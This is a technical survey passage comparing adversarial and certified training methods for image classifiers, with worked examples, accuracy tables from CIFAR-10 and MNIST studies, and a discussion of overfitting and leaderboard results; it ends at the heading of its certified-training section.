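# Robust-training methods for neural networks compared: loss, verifier, training cost and robustness achieved

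## The worst-case loss and its two bounds

Robust training is a family of methods for training neural networks to keep their answer when someone deliberately makes a small change to the input. It is needed because of adversarial examples, which are inputs that a network gets wrong even though they differ from an ordinary, correctly classified input by so little that a person may not notice. Image classifiers are the standard case. In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2018) trained an ordinary network on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The network misclassified 1.07% of the unaltered test images, and 81.68% when an attack could shift every pixel by up to a tenth of the brightness range.

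Adversarial training attacks the network during training and minimises the loss on the attacked inputs. Certified training minimises a proven upper bound on the loss any attacker can cause, and hybrid training uses both quantities. All of these methods approximate the worst-case loss, which takes too much computation to calculate exactly. Much of the difference between them is in which approximation they use and how far it is from the true value.

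### What the attacker may do and what training should minimise

An attacker with no limits could swap a picture of a cat for a picture of a dog, so the attacker must be restricted to small changes. The usual limit is a perturbation radius, written ε. The attacker may change every input coordinate (for a colour image, each of the three colour values of each pixel) at once, by at most ε in either direction. Some papers give ε as a fraction of the brightness range, such as 0.3. Others count brightness steps, such as 8/255 for eight of a pixel's 255 steps. S(x, ε) is the set of inputs the attacker can reach from x. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may move pixels by more than half the range can turn any picture into uniform grey, which limits how large ε can sensibly be.

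A classifier computes a score for every class and picks the class with the highest score. The margin against a rival class is the correct class's score minus the rival's. With ten classes there are nine margins, and the answer is correct when all nine are positive. The network is robust at x when all nine stay positive everywhere in S(x, ε).

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, depends on the scores only through these margins:

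L = log(1 + e^(−m₁) + e^(−m₂) + …), with one term for each rival class.

The loss falls as any margin increases. If any margin is zero or negative, the loss is at least log 2 (about 0.693), so a loss below log 2 means the answer is correct.

Ordinary training minimises the average of this loss over the training inputs as they are. Mądry and colleagues took a different objective as their central object, one whose form goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald:

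minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in S(x, ε) of L(x′, y; θ) ]

θ is the network's weights and y is the correct label. The bracket is the worst-case loss at x, the highest loss any allowed perturbation can cause. The attacker maximises the loss inside the bracket and training minimises the result, so the expression is called the min-max objective. Because the inner maximum covers every allowed perturbation, pushing it below 0.693 at an input guarantees, in principle, that no allowed attack can change the answer there.

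### A network small enough to solve by hand

Take a network with one input x and two classes, hence one margin:

margin(x) = 1.5 + ReLU(x + 1) − 3·ReLU(x)

ReLU(z), the most common non-linear step in these networks, is the larger of z and 0. The unperturbed input is x = 0 and the radius is 1, so the attacker may pick any x between −1 and 1. With a single margin, the loss is log(1 + e^(−margin)). At x = 0, the margin is 2.5 and the loss is 0.079.

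On this range x + 1 never goes below zero, so the first ReLU is always on and outputs x + 1. The second is off when x is negative and on when x is positive, which makes it an unstable neuron: its state depends on the perturbation. When x is negative, the margin is 2.5 + x, which falls to 1.5 at x = −1. When x is positive, the margin is 2.5 − 2x, which falls to 0.5 at x = 1. The true minimum margin is therefore 0.5, and the worst-case loss is 0.474. Since the two cases cover the whole range and the minimum is positive, they prove that the network is robust at this input.

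### Why nobody computes the inner maximum in training

One unstable neuron gave two cases, so n of them can give up to 2ⁿ. Within each case the network is linear and the problem is easy to solve. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) worked on collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft with 300 ReLUs each, which is tiny by the standards of image classification. Checking every case for one of these networks could still mean solving up to 2³⁰⁰ of them, a number with 91 digits. They also proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case, and few computer scientists expect one to be found. An appendix to *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) extends the result to the inner maximum, showing that finding the perturbation with the highest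 loss is NP-hard when each coordinate has its own lower and upper limit.

Finding a ReLU network's exact maximum output is hard because a small network can encode the satisfiability problem, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables makes every clause of a formula true. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, builds a network with one hidden layer and four ReLUs per clause whose inputs lie between 0 and 1. For a formula with m clauses, its maximum output is exactly (m − u)/3, where u is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves false. Fractional inputs cannot raise this maximum, because rounding them to 0 or 1 never lowers the output. The formula is therefore satisfiable exactly when the maximum is m/3, so a fast method for computing the maximum would also solve satisfiability quickly.

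The general problem remains hard even if an approximate answer is enough. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) shows this for an attacker with a limit on the sum of all changes rather than on the largest one. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the smallest successful attack to within a factor of 0.99 ln n, where n is the number of neurons. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that approximating a ReLU network's maximum within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. It also shows that listing all the linear pieces is close to the best possible general method, under the common assumption that satisfiability needs exponential time. That method's running time has the number of input coordinates in its exponent, and a CIFAR-10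 image, a 32-by-32 colour picture from the other standard benchmark, has 3,072 of them.

Soltanalian showed mathematically that exact verification stays hard even when independent random noise is added to every weight, so the difficulty is not limited to networks with precisely aligned weights. The result relies on a standard complexity assumption and holds even for networks with one hidden layer.

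These results concern the worst possible network, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard. Katz and colleagues found that their search could ignore many of the ReLUs, and they proved properties of the aircraft networks. But Weng and colleagues note that verifying a single input to a network of that size could take a few hours. Verifiers have improved a great deal since, though *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) still describes networks of more than a few million neurons as a challenge. Training is far more demanding than a one-off check, because a hundred passes over CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images require computing five million inner maxima, with the network's weights changing throughout.

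Mądry and colleagues offer the best reason to think that the loss found by an attack is close to the worst case. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the loss while staying within the radius. On a handful of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points per image. The runs ended in many different places, but their final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack that relies on gradients alone would do much better. The experiment only tests what gradient attacks can find, and they concede that it does not rule out an isolated perturbation with a much higher loss.

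### Bounding it from both sides

If the worst-case loss is out of reach, one can still trap it between two numbers that are cheap to compute.

The lower bound is the attack loss, which is the loss at the input where an attack ends. That input is inside S(x, ε), so its loss cannot exceed the maximum over S(x, ε).

For the upper one, suppose a program has proved a lower bound on each margin, valid throughout S(x, ε). The loss rises when margins fall, so putting these lower bounds into the formula for L gives a number that no allowed input can exceed. That number is the bound loss. Wong and Kolter proved the inequality for every loss that is monotonic in this way and that stays the same when all scores shift by a constant. Cross-entropy meets both conditions. Together, as Fan and Li (2020), in *Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness*, write it out:

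attack loss ≤ worst-case loss ≤ bound loss

In the example network both inequalities are strict. A gradient attack that starts at x = −0.2 moves left at every step, because the margin falls in that direction, and stops at the edge, x = −1, with margin 1.5. To reach the true worst case, it would have to cross x = 0, where the loss is lowest. An attack that started to the right of zero would have succeeded. With uniformly random starts, one attempt misses half the time and ten attempts all miss about once in a thousand runs, which is why serious evaluations restart their attacks.

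Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives the other bound, a margin of −1.5. It computes a lower and an upper bound on each neuron's value, layer by layer. To get the margin, IBP combines the lowest value of one ReLU with the highest value of the other, although no single x produces both.

| Quantity in the example network | Obtained from | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural loss | the unperturbed input, x = 0 | 2.5 | 0.079 |
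| Attack loss | gradient attack from −0.2, ending at x = −1 | 1.5 | 0.201 |
| Worst-case loss | true minimum of the margin, x = 1 | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| Bound loss | interval bounds | −1.5 | 1.701 |

The input is robust. The attack's failure to change the network's answer is consistent with this but doesn't prove it, and the interval bound is unable to prove it either.

With more than two classes, the bound loss can exceed the worst-case loss even if every minimum margin is exact. The formula sets all the margins to their minimums at once, but a perturbation that lowers the margin over one class may raise the margin over another.

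Training to reduce the bound loss lowers a cap on the worst-case loss, which training to reduce the attack loss doesn't do, since the attack may miss the worst case. The bound loss isn't necessarily the better objective, though, because training on a bound that is far too high can reduce the network's accuracy. A small gap between the two bounds doesn't show that a network is good either. Fan and Li mention the extreme case of a ReLU network with only positive weights. Interval bounds on its outputs are exact because every output rises with every input, but few useful classifiers have only positive weights.

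### Natural, adversarial and certified accuracy

The same sandwich holds when one counts errors instead of adding up losses, and it yields the three figures that papers on robust training report. Natural accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly when nobody has perturbed them. Adversarial accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under every attack the evaluators tried. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier, a program that looks for proofs, has shown that the answer is correct throughout S(x, ε). The figure one would really like is the share of inputs that are in fact robust, and it lies between the last two:

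certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ adversarial accuracy ≤ natural accuracy

(The last step assumes that the attacker may also leave the input unchanged.) Besides their ordinary MNIST network, Wong and Kolter trained one on a bound loss, with ε = 0.1. Converted from error rates, its natural accuracy was 98.20%, its accuracy under PGD was 95.89% and its certified accuracy was 94.18%. Its true robust accuracy on those test images therefore lies between the last two figures, which are less than two points apart. For the ordinary network, the range is 0 to 18.32%.

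Natural accuracy establishes nothing about perturbed inputs. Adversarial accuracy gives only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, and the bound falls as attacks improve. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against PGD at radius 8/255, with 87.3% natural accuracy. Its accuracy was 56.1% against a single gradient step, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% against twenty. Their MNIST network at ε = 0.3 scored 93.2% against PGD with 40 steps and one start, but 89.3% against PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts. Only the attack changed in each comparison, so an adversarial accuracy means little without the name of the attack.

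Certified accuracy is a floor, and no future attack within the radius can push the network below it on those test inputs. But the floor belongs to the network and the verifier together. An incomplete verifier is fast and can fail on inputs that are robust. A complete verifier settles every case if it has enough time, and evaluators always set a time limit. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025), in *CTBENCH*, a benchmark of certified training, give a stark example on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

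| Training method | Natural accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 78.71% | 35.93% | about 0 |
| IBP | 48.51% | 35.48% | 35.28% |

The two networks have similar accuracy under attack. The first row shows zero because the verifier could not certify any of the first ten test images within 1,000 seconds each, and Mao and colleagues then entered the rest as roughly zero. It is not evidence that the PGD-trained network is fragile. Ten images are a small sample, but the same thing happened with the PGD-trained networks on all the other datasets and radii they tried. The advantage of IBP training here was that the verifier could prove robustness, but it lowered natural accuracy by 30 points.

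A certificate covers only perturbations within the chosen radius. Wong and Kolter list rotations, translations and specially made glasses among the attacks it does not cover. For a new image without a known label, it shows only that the network gives the same answer throughout S(x, ε), and that answer may be wrong. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, also warn that some verification tools are sound only for exact real arithmetic, whereas computers run networks in rounded floating-point arithmetic. A proof with a large margin probably still holds under rounding, but the certificate alone does not guarantee it.

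### An early comparison of the methods

Fan and Li (AAAI 2021) made one of the earlier attempts to compare the training methods. The table below keeps their ticks but renames the losses to match the terms used above.

| Method | Training loss | Bounding method | Efficiency | Empirical robustness | Provable robustness | No weight tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | natural loss | n/a | ✓ | | | n/a |
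| FGSM (2015) | attack loss | n/a | ✓ | ✓ | | n/a |
| FGSM with random start (2020) | attack loss | n/a | ✓ | ✓ | | n/a |
| PGD (2018) | attack loss | n/a | | ✓ | | n/a |
| COLT (2020) | attack loss on latent examples | RefineZono | | ✓ | ✓ | n/a |
| DiffAI (2018) | bound loss | DeepZ | ✓ (qualified) | | ✓ | n/a |
| CROWN-IBP (2020) | natural + bound loss | CROWN + IBP | ✓ | | ✓ | |
| IBP (2018) | natural + bound loss | IBP | ✓ | | ✓ | |
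| AdvIBP (Fan and Li) | attack + bound loss | IBP | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, is an attack with a single gradient step. COLT attacks the network at intermediate layers, within regions of neuron values that the verifier RefineZono computes. It also uses RefineZono to certify the finished network, but not to build a bound loss. DeepZ, RefineZono and CROWN bound a network more tightly than intervals do, but more slowly. DiffAI's efficiency tick is qualified because DiffAI trains fastest with interval bounds but achieves its best robustness with DeepZ.

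Fan and Li count five dimensions, four of which are columns of ticks: efficiency, empirical robustness, provable robustness, and freedom from tuning the weights that balance several losses. The fifth is presumably the loss together with its bounding method, which they list without ticks.

Separating the loss from the bounding method was a good idea, but the ticks are less helpful because they can stand for either "a desirable property or an explicit consideration". FGSM training gets the same tick for empirical robustness as PGD training, although Mądry and colleagues had found that at large radii networks trained on FGSM attacks overfit to them and had no robustness against PGD. IBP gets no tick in that column, which can only mean that its loss contains no attack. IBP training does give empirical robustness, since by the chain of inequalities a network's accuracy under any attack is at least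 the accuracy a verifier proves. In the benchmark of Mao and colleagues, IBP came within half a point of PGD training's adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. At 2/255 it trailed by about 16 points but still kept 56.10% accuracy under attack.

The efficiency column compares the training time of one pass over the data with that of ordinary training. It leaves out how many passes a method needs and how long the proof takes afterwards. The weight-tuning column applies to only three of the nine methods, and of those only Fan and Li's own method passes.

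It is more useful to compare the methods on four axes: loss, verifier, cost and accuracy. The loss is what training minimises, and it may be based on an attack, a bound or a mixture of the two. The verifier is the program that certifies the trained network, and it can differ from the program that computed the bounds during training. Cost includes training, the search for good settings and the time spent on proofs. Accuracy covers the numerical values of all three accuracies at a stated radius.

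## Adversarial training: losses computed on attacks

Adversarial training replaces the worst-case loss with the attack loss, which it computes for each batch of images using the network's current weights. The attack may take one gradient step or many, and some methods add a second term to the loss.

### PGD training and where the attack starts

The standard version is the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues. If δ is the perturbation, α the size of an attack step and N the number of steps, one update of the weights θ works like this:

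1. Set δ to zero or to random values between −ε and ε.
2. Repeat N times: δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇L(x + δ, y; θ))).
3. Take a gradient step on θ that lowers L(x + δ, y; θ).

Step 2 takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The gradient's sign gives the direction in which changing each coordinate raises the loss, and every coordinate moves by α in that direction. The clip then limits each coordinate's total change to ε. Step 3 computes ordinary cross-entropy on the attacked image only. Each attack step needs its own gradient, so training takes roughly N times as long as usual, according to *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020).

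Mądry and colleagues justify step 3 with Danskin's theorem, by which the gradient at the worst-case input gives a descent direction for the worst-case loss. This requires that the attack has found the worst case and that the loss is smooth, but a ReLU network's loss isn't smooth everywhere.

The example network has margin 1.5 + ReLU(x + 1) − 3·ReLU(x). The attack from x = −0.2 stops at x = −1, where the loss is 0.201, and misses the worst case. The attack from x = 0.2, with a step size of 0.25, moves to 0.45, 0.7, 0.95 and, after clipping, 1, where the loss reaches its maximum of 0.474.

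The starting point also affects which weights training can correct. The worst case comes from the weight of −3 on the second ReLU's output. At x = 1 that ReLU outputs 1, so an update moves the weight towards zero and raises the worst-case margin. At x = −1 the ReLU outputs 0, so the update does not change the weight. With a fresh random start each time, about half the updates would change this weight.

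### FGSM, random starts and free training

FGSM takes its one gradient step at full size, starting from the unperturbed image:

δ = ε · sign(∇L(x, y; θ))

If the loss were linear throughout S(x, ε), FGSM would find the exact worst case, since a linear function is largest when every coordinate is at one of its limits. In the example network, x = 0 lies on a kink. Deep-learning software usually sets the slope of a ReLU at zero to zero, and with that convention FGSM always moves to x = −1.

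Wong and colleagues changed the starting point to a random δ between −ε and ε. Their method then takes one step of 1.25ε and clips the result. The loss is still cross-entropy on the attacked image.

Shafahi and colleagues introduced "free" training in 2019. It uses a single backward pass to compute the gradients for both the image and the weights. It updates δ and θ at the same time, repeats this m times on the same batch, and carries δ over to the next batch. It makes m times fewer passes over the data to keep the total computation near that of ordinary training.

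Wong and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using the same accelerated training techniques for each. They tested with 50-step PGD and ten restarts.

| Attack used in training | Natural accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the unperturbed image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
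| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Free training, m = 8 | 78.38% | 46.18% |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

"Fast is better than free" concludes that random-start FGSM is as effective as PGD training. Its own figures don't quite support this, because seven-step PGD was 4.6 points better. Random-start FGSM does match free training and the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported for their original network.

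### Catastrophic overfitting

The two zeros in the table come from catastrophic overfitting, in which a model trained on single-step attacks suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports an FGSM run in which this happened around epoch 23. Accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, so the failure would have looked like an improvement in the training loss, which is computed on FGSM examples.

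They traced the failure to a loss of local linearity. They measured this with gradient alignment, the average cosine between the loss gradient at x and the gradient at a random point in S(x, ε). It equals one if the loss is linear there and is close to zero if the two gradients are nearly perpendicular. When alignment falls close to zero, the direction that FGSM computes at the starting point is useless by the end of a full-size step. They produced the same failure in a network with a single convolutional layer and a few filters, so depth is not the cause.

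Why does a random start help? Wong and colleagues suggested that it gives training a greater variety of perturbations. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing every PGD perturbation in training to a corner of the allowed region, which removes that variety. Accuracy was 50.64%, against 50.48% for normal PGD training. Their own explanation is that a random start followed by clipping gives a shorter perturbation, over which a linear approximation is more accurate. The root-mean-square change per coordinate is at most

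√(−α³/(6ε) + α²/2 + ε²/3)

For α = 1.25ε and ε = 8/255, that is about 7/255. Plain FGSM with a matching step of 7/255 and no randomness reached 45.35%, against 45.60% with the random start. Full-size FGSM reached 36.35%. All three runs used early stopping.

A random start only postpones the collapse. With a step size of 1.25ε, it worked up to a radius of 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was zero. Longer training brings the collapse back even at moderate radii. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that a random start delayed it from about epoch 20 to epoch 70. Free training has the same weakness. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), its robust accuracy fell to 0.00% at 16/255, while ten-step PGD training kept 22.29%.

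Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, examined the collapse more closely by saving the weights of an FGSM run every 100 batches. Between two neighbouring checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while natural accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. A moving average of the weights stayed robust throughout. Pan evaluated networks along the straight line from these averaged weights to the collapsed ones and found that the training loss changed by no more than 7.5%, while robustness fell by 69–77%. The FGSM loss therefore provides very little gradient to move the weights back. Images with small margins tended to lose their robustness first.

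The collapse is easy to detect with a strong enough attack. Wong and colleagues measure PGD accuracy on a small batch during training and stop when it drops. A weak attack can be misleading. In Pan's run, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% while ten-step PGD was breaking the network. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions also gives some warning, falling from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200–300 batches before the drop, but checks made once per epoch miss this.

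The simplest remedy is a shorter step, at the price of training on weaker attacks. The other remedies fall roughly into those that change the attack, those that change the loss and those that repair the weights:

- N-FGSM adds noise from a wider range, typically up to 2ε, and omits the clip. At 12/255, where FGSM with and without a random start both scored zero, it kept 30.17% in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025).
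- FGSM-PGI, the method of Jia and colleagues, starts from earlier perturbations. The survey *Adversarial Training* by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describes three sources for them: the previous batch, the previous epoch, and a running average with momentum.
- GradAlign, from Andriushchenko and Flammarion, adds a penalty of one minus the gradient alignment to the FGSM loss.
- A few batches of PGD training can rescue a collapsing run, according to *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), which reports repeated collapses and recoveries within one run.
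- Bound losses can also prevent the collapse, as De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) show in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*.

Pan resets the weights to their moving average whenever PGD accuracy on held-out images falls more than eight points below its best. He applied this to a single-step method that also penalises differences between the scores of clean and attacked images. Half the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, compared with none of the four that used it. This is limited evidence, since the reset never triggered in three of those four runs, and Pan concedes that four successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 53%. The reset doesn't work for plain FGSM training, where the moving average eventually drifts as well.

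*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compares more than twenty methods on the same ResNet-18, a small standard image network, trained without extra data. The last column below gives accuracy under AutoAttack, a stronger test than PGD, with the standard deviation over three runs.

| Training method | Natural accuracy | 50-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.17% | 42.49% | 37.28 ± 0.30% |
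| FGSM, random start | 77.66% | 48.27% | 43.09 ± 5.33% |
| Free training | 75.20% | 48.83% | 44.34 ± 0.17% |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 53.07% | 47.77 ± 0.41% |
| GradAlign | 79.39% | 52.87% | 47.99 ± 0.62% |
| FGSM-PGI | 79.72% | 55.82% | 49.89 ± 0.08% |
| PGD | 85.35% | 46.31% | 44.33 ± 0.08% |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36% | 54.17% | 50.49 ± 0.15% |

FGSM scores above zero here because Pan and Yao kept the checkpoint with the best PGD accuracy on held-out images. They say good single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training, but the single-step methods all used weight averaging, so the fair comparison is with the last row. No single-step method in the benchmark beat that row on CIFAR-10. Pan's later method came within 0.04 points, at 50.45%.

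### TRADES, MART and weight perturbation

PGD training has no setting that trades natural accuracy against robustness. TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, has one. It minimises

L(x, y; θ) + β · max over x′ in S(x, ε) of KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′))

Here p(x) is the list of class probabilities that the network computes for x. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two lists are identical and grows as they differ more. The first term is ordinary cross-entropy on the unperturbed image. The second penalises changes in the prediction under perturbation, even if the original prediction was wrong, because it doesn't use the label y. PGD training has one term, which compares the prediction on the attacked image with the label. A larger β puts more weight on stability and less on natural accuracy.

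The attack differs too, maximising the divergence instead of the cross-entropy. TRADES starts it from x plus a little random noise, because the divergence and its gradient are both zero at x.

In the example network, the correct class has probability 0.924 at x = 0 and 0.622 at x = 1, and the divergence between the two predictions is 0.243. With β = 5, the TRADES loss is about 1.3. If the attack ends at x = −1 instead, the divergence is 0.047 and the loss is about 0.31. The worst-case cross-entropy, 0.474, lies between these two losses, so the TRADES loss is neither a lower nor an upper bound on it.

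MART comes from *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* (2020). It finds x′ with an ordinary PGD attack and minimises

−log p_y(x′) − log(1 − max over k ≠ y of p_k(x′)) + λ · (1 − p_y(x)) · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′))

The first part of the loss is cross-entropy on the attacked image, and the second penalises confidence in the most probable wrong class. The third is the TRADES divergence, weighted by one minus the probability that the network gives the correct class on the unattacked image. This weight is 1 − 0.924 = 0.076 in the example network, but it is 0.8 for an image whose correct class gets a probability of only 0.2. The third part therefore acts mostly on images that the network classifies poorly even without an attack.

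Adversarial weight perturbation, from *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020), attacks the weights as well as the images:

minimise over θ the maximum over v of the average of L(x′, y; θ + v)

The change v to each layer's weights is limited to a small fraction of their size. In practice, each training step attacks the images, takes a gradient step on the weights to raise the loss, computes the update at these changed weights, and applies it to the original weights. This favours weights for which nearby weights also give a low loss. The method can be combined with the PGD or the TRADES loss.

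RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, lists three of these methods on the same architecture, WideResNet-34-10, without extra data. PGD training scores 44.04%, TRADES 53.08% (at a radius of 7.9/255) and weight perturbation 56.17%. The MART entry, at 56.29%, used additional data and a different network. The length of training also has a large effect, so these gains can't all be credited to the loss functions.

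### Robust overfitting

In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020), Rice, Wong and Kolter found that during PGD training, adversarial accuracy on test images typically peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate, then declines even though adversarial accuracy on the training images keeps improving. In ordinary image classification, training for too long usually does little harm to test accuracy.

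Robust overfitting is gradual and affects training with strong multi-step attacks. The network becomes more robust on the training images, whereas in catastrophic overfitting it loses its robustness to PGD on both training and test images.

The basic remedy is to measure PGD accuracy on held-out images and keep the best checkpoint. Rice and colleagues found that this alone let PGD training match most of the newer methods, including TRADES. Their leaderboard entry scores 53.42%, slightly above TRADES, though with a wider network. Weight perturbation was designed for the same problem. In the Pan and Yao benchmark, averaging the weights over training raised the AutoAttack accuracy of PGD training by six points and lowered natural accuracy by three. The runs with and without averaging had both kept their best checkpoint, so averaging must provide a benefit that early stopping doesn't. More training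 data also helps, and the leading entries rely on it heavily.

### AutoAttack and why earlier defences failed

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all of them. The first two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One increases the cross-entropy, and the other targets one incorrect class at a time. The third searches for the smallest change to the image that changes the predicted class. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes to square patches and uses no gradients.

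The choice of test attack can change which method ranks higher. In the Pan and Yao benchmark, FGSM-PGI scores 1.7 points higher than averaged PGD training under 50-step PGD but 0.6 points lower under AutoAttack. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* reports a larger difference between the two tests for its own method, which scored 51.31% under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack.

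Many early defences failed because they made the gradient useless to attackers without making the network robust, a problem known as gradient masking. For instance, lowering the constant in the example network from 1.5 to 0.5 changes the margin at x = 1 to −0.5, so the network can be fooled. Multiplying all its scores by 100 then changes none of its answers, but at x = 0.2 it raises the margin to 110 and makes the gradient of the cross-entropy so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero. PGD starting there never moves, so the evaluator wrongly records the input as robust. The targeted attack in AutoAttack avoids this particular failure with a loss that stays the same when all scores are multiplied by a constant.

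Other defences hide the gradient by adding randomness, using steps that have no useful derivative, or running an optimisation for every test image. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) restricts such defences on the grounds that they often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness. The bottom of its leaderboard supports this, with four defences from 2019 and 2020 that have natural accuracies of 89–94% but adversarial accuracies between 0.00% and 1.35%.

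No fixed set of attacks can cover every defence, so careful evaluators also write adaptive attacks, which target the mechanism of one defence. A defence that keeps only the largest activations in each layer scored 18.50% under AutoAttack and 7.40% after 30 restarts of Square Attack. Another defence, based on differential equations, fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when evaluators attacked the network it was built on and tested the defence on the resulting images.

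PGD training has held up much better. Mądry and colleagues reported 45.8% in 2017, and the leaderboard now lists their method at 44.04%. The leaderboard also includes a network trained with the certified method CROWN-IBP, which scores 32.64% under AutoAttack and has a proven accuracy of 32.24%. AutoAttack therefore overestimates this network's robust accuracy by at most 0.4 points. Verifiers mostly fail on adversarially trained networks, so we don't know whether AutoAttack is as accurate on them.

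### The leaderboard and the limits of scale

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) has the highest verified score on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 73.71%. The next entries on the leaderboard, as of April 2026, are *MeanSparse* (2024), which modifies the top-scoring network after training; a smaller network from Bartoldson and colleagues; *Robust Principles* (2023); and *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023).

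| Entry | Synthetic training images | Natural accuracy | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues, WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| *MeanSparse* on that network | 300 million | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, WideResNet-82-8 | 300 million | 93.11% | 71.59% | 71.59% |
| *Robust Principles* | 50 million | 93.27% | 71.07% | 71.07% |
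| *Better Diffusion Models* | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% | 70.69% |

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so these entries add images from generative models. The best entry that lists no extra data, real or synthetic, scores 58.09%.

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know how far scale could go. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 to 316 million weights, on sets of 5 to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. All of them used the TRADES loss with β = 5 and ten PGD steps. They then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images:

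loss = A/N^a + B/D^b + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and E is what remains when both are infinite. B and E also depend on the quality of the synthetic images. Training takes about 7,822 · N · D arithmetic operations, compared with the usual estimate of 6 · N · D for language models. The difference is partly due to the ten attack steps and partly due to the convolutional network reusing each weight at many positions in the image.

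With good synthetic images, the best use of more compute is to increase network size (N) and the amount of training data (D) at about the same rate. Earlier work had used networks that were too large for their data. A network with 79 million weights scored about one point higher than the previous leader, which had 267 million weights and used the same training compute. Training the record network took more than 10²¹ operations and used 500 million samples, drawn from 300 million synthetic images with real ones mixed in.

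The fitted curve levels off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Reaching human performance would take an estimated 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the GPUs available at the time. The 2,629 attacked images that the study's best network got wrong were shown to people to see what the last 10% consisted of. Of these, 727 were judged invalid because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or made the image look like another class. Without the invalid images, the network's score rises to 79.49%.

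Average human accuracy on the full attacked test set was 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling, but I would not rely on this match.

The study's three human participants were all members of the research team, and the figure is based on the assumption that they would have recognised every image the network got right. The attacks were aimed at the network, so the result is little evidence of how people would do against attacks designed for them.

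Pan and Yao raise a different concern, that some of the hundreds of millions of synthetic images used for training may be too close to the test data, which would inflate the scores. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 71.7% with a network trained on synthetic images alone. This result shows that synthetic images are a good substitute for real ones, but it doesn't settle whether some are too close to the test set.

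Progress on the best robust accuracy has stalled since 2024. *MeanSparse* seemed to beat the record by 1.57 points, but its accuracy fell to 73.10% when evaluators computed gradients using a smooth approximation of its non-differentiable step. That is 0.61 points below the network it was meant to improve.

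## Certified training: losses computed on proven bounds

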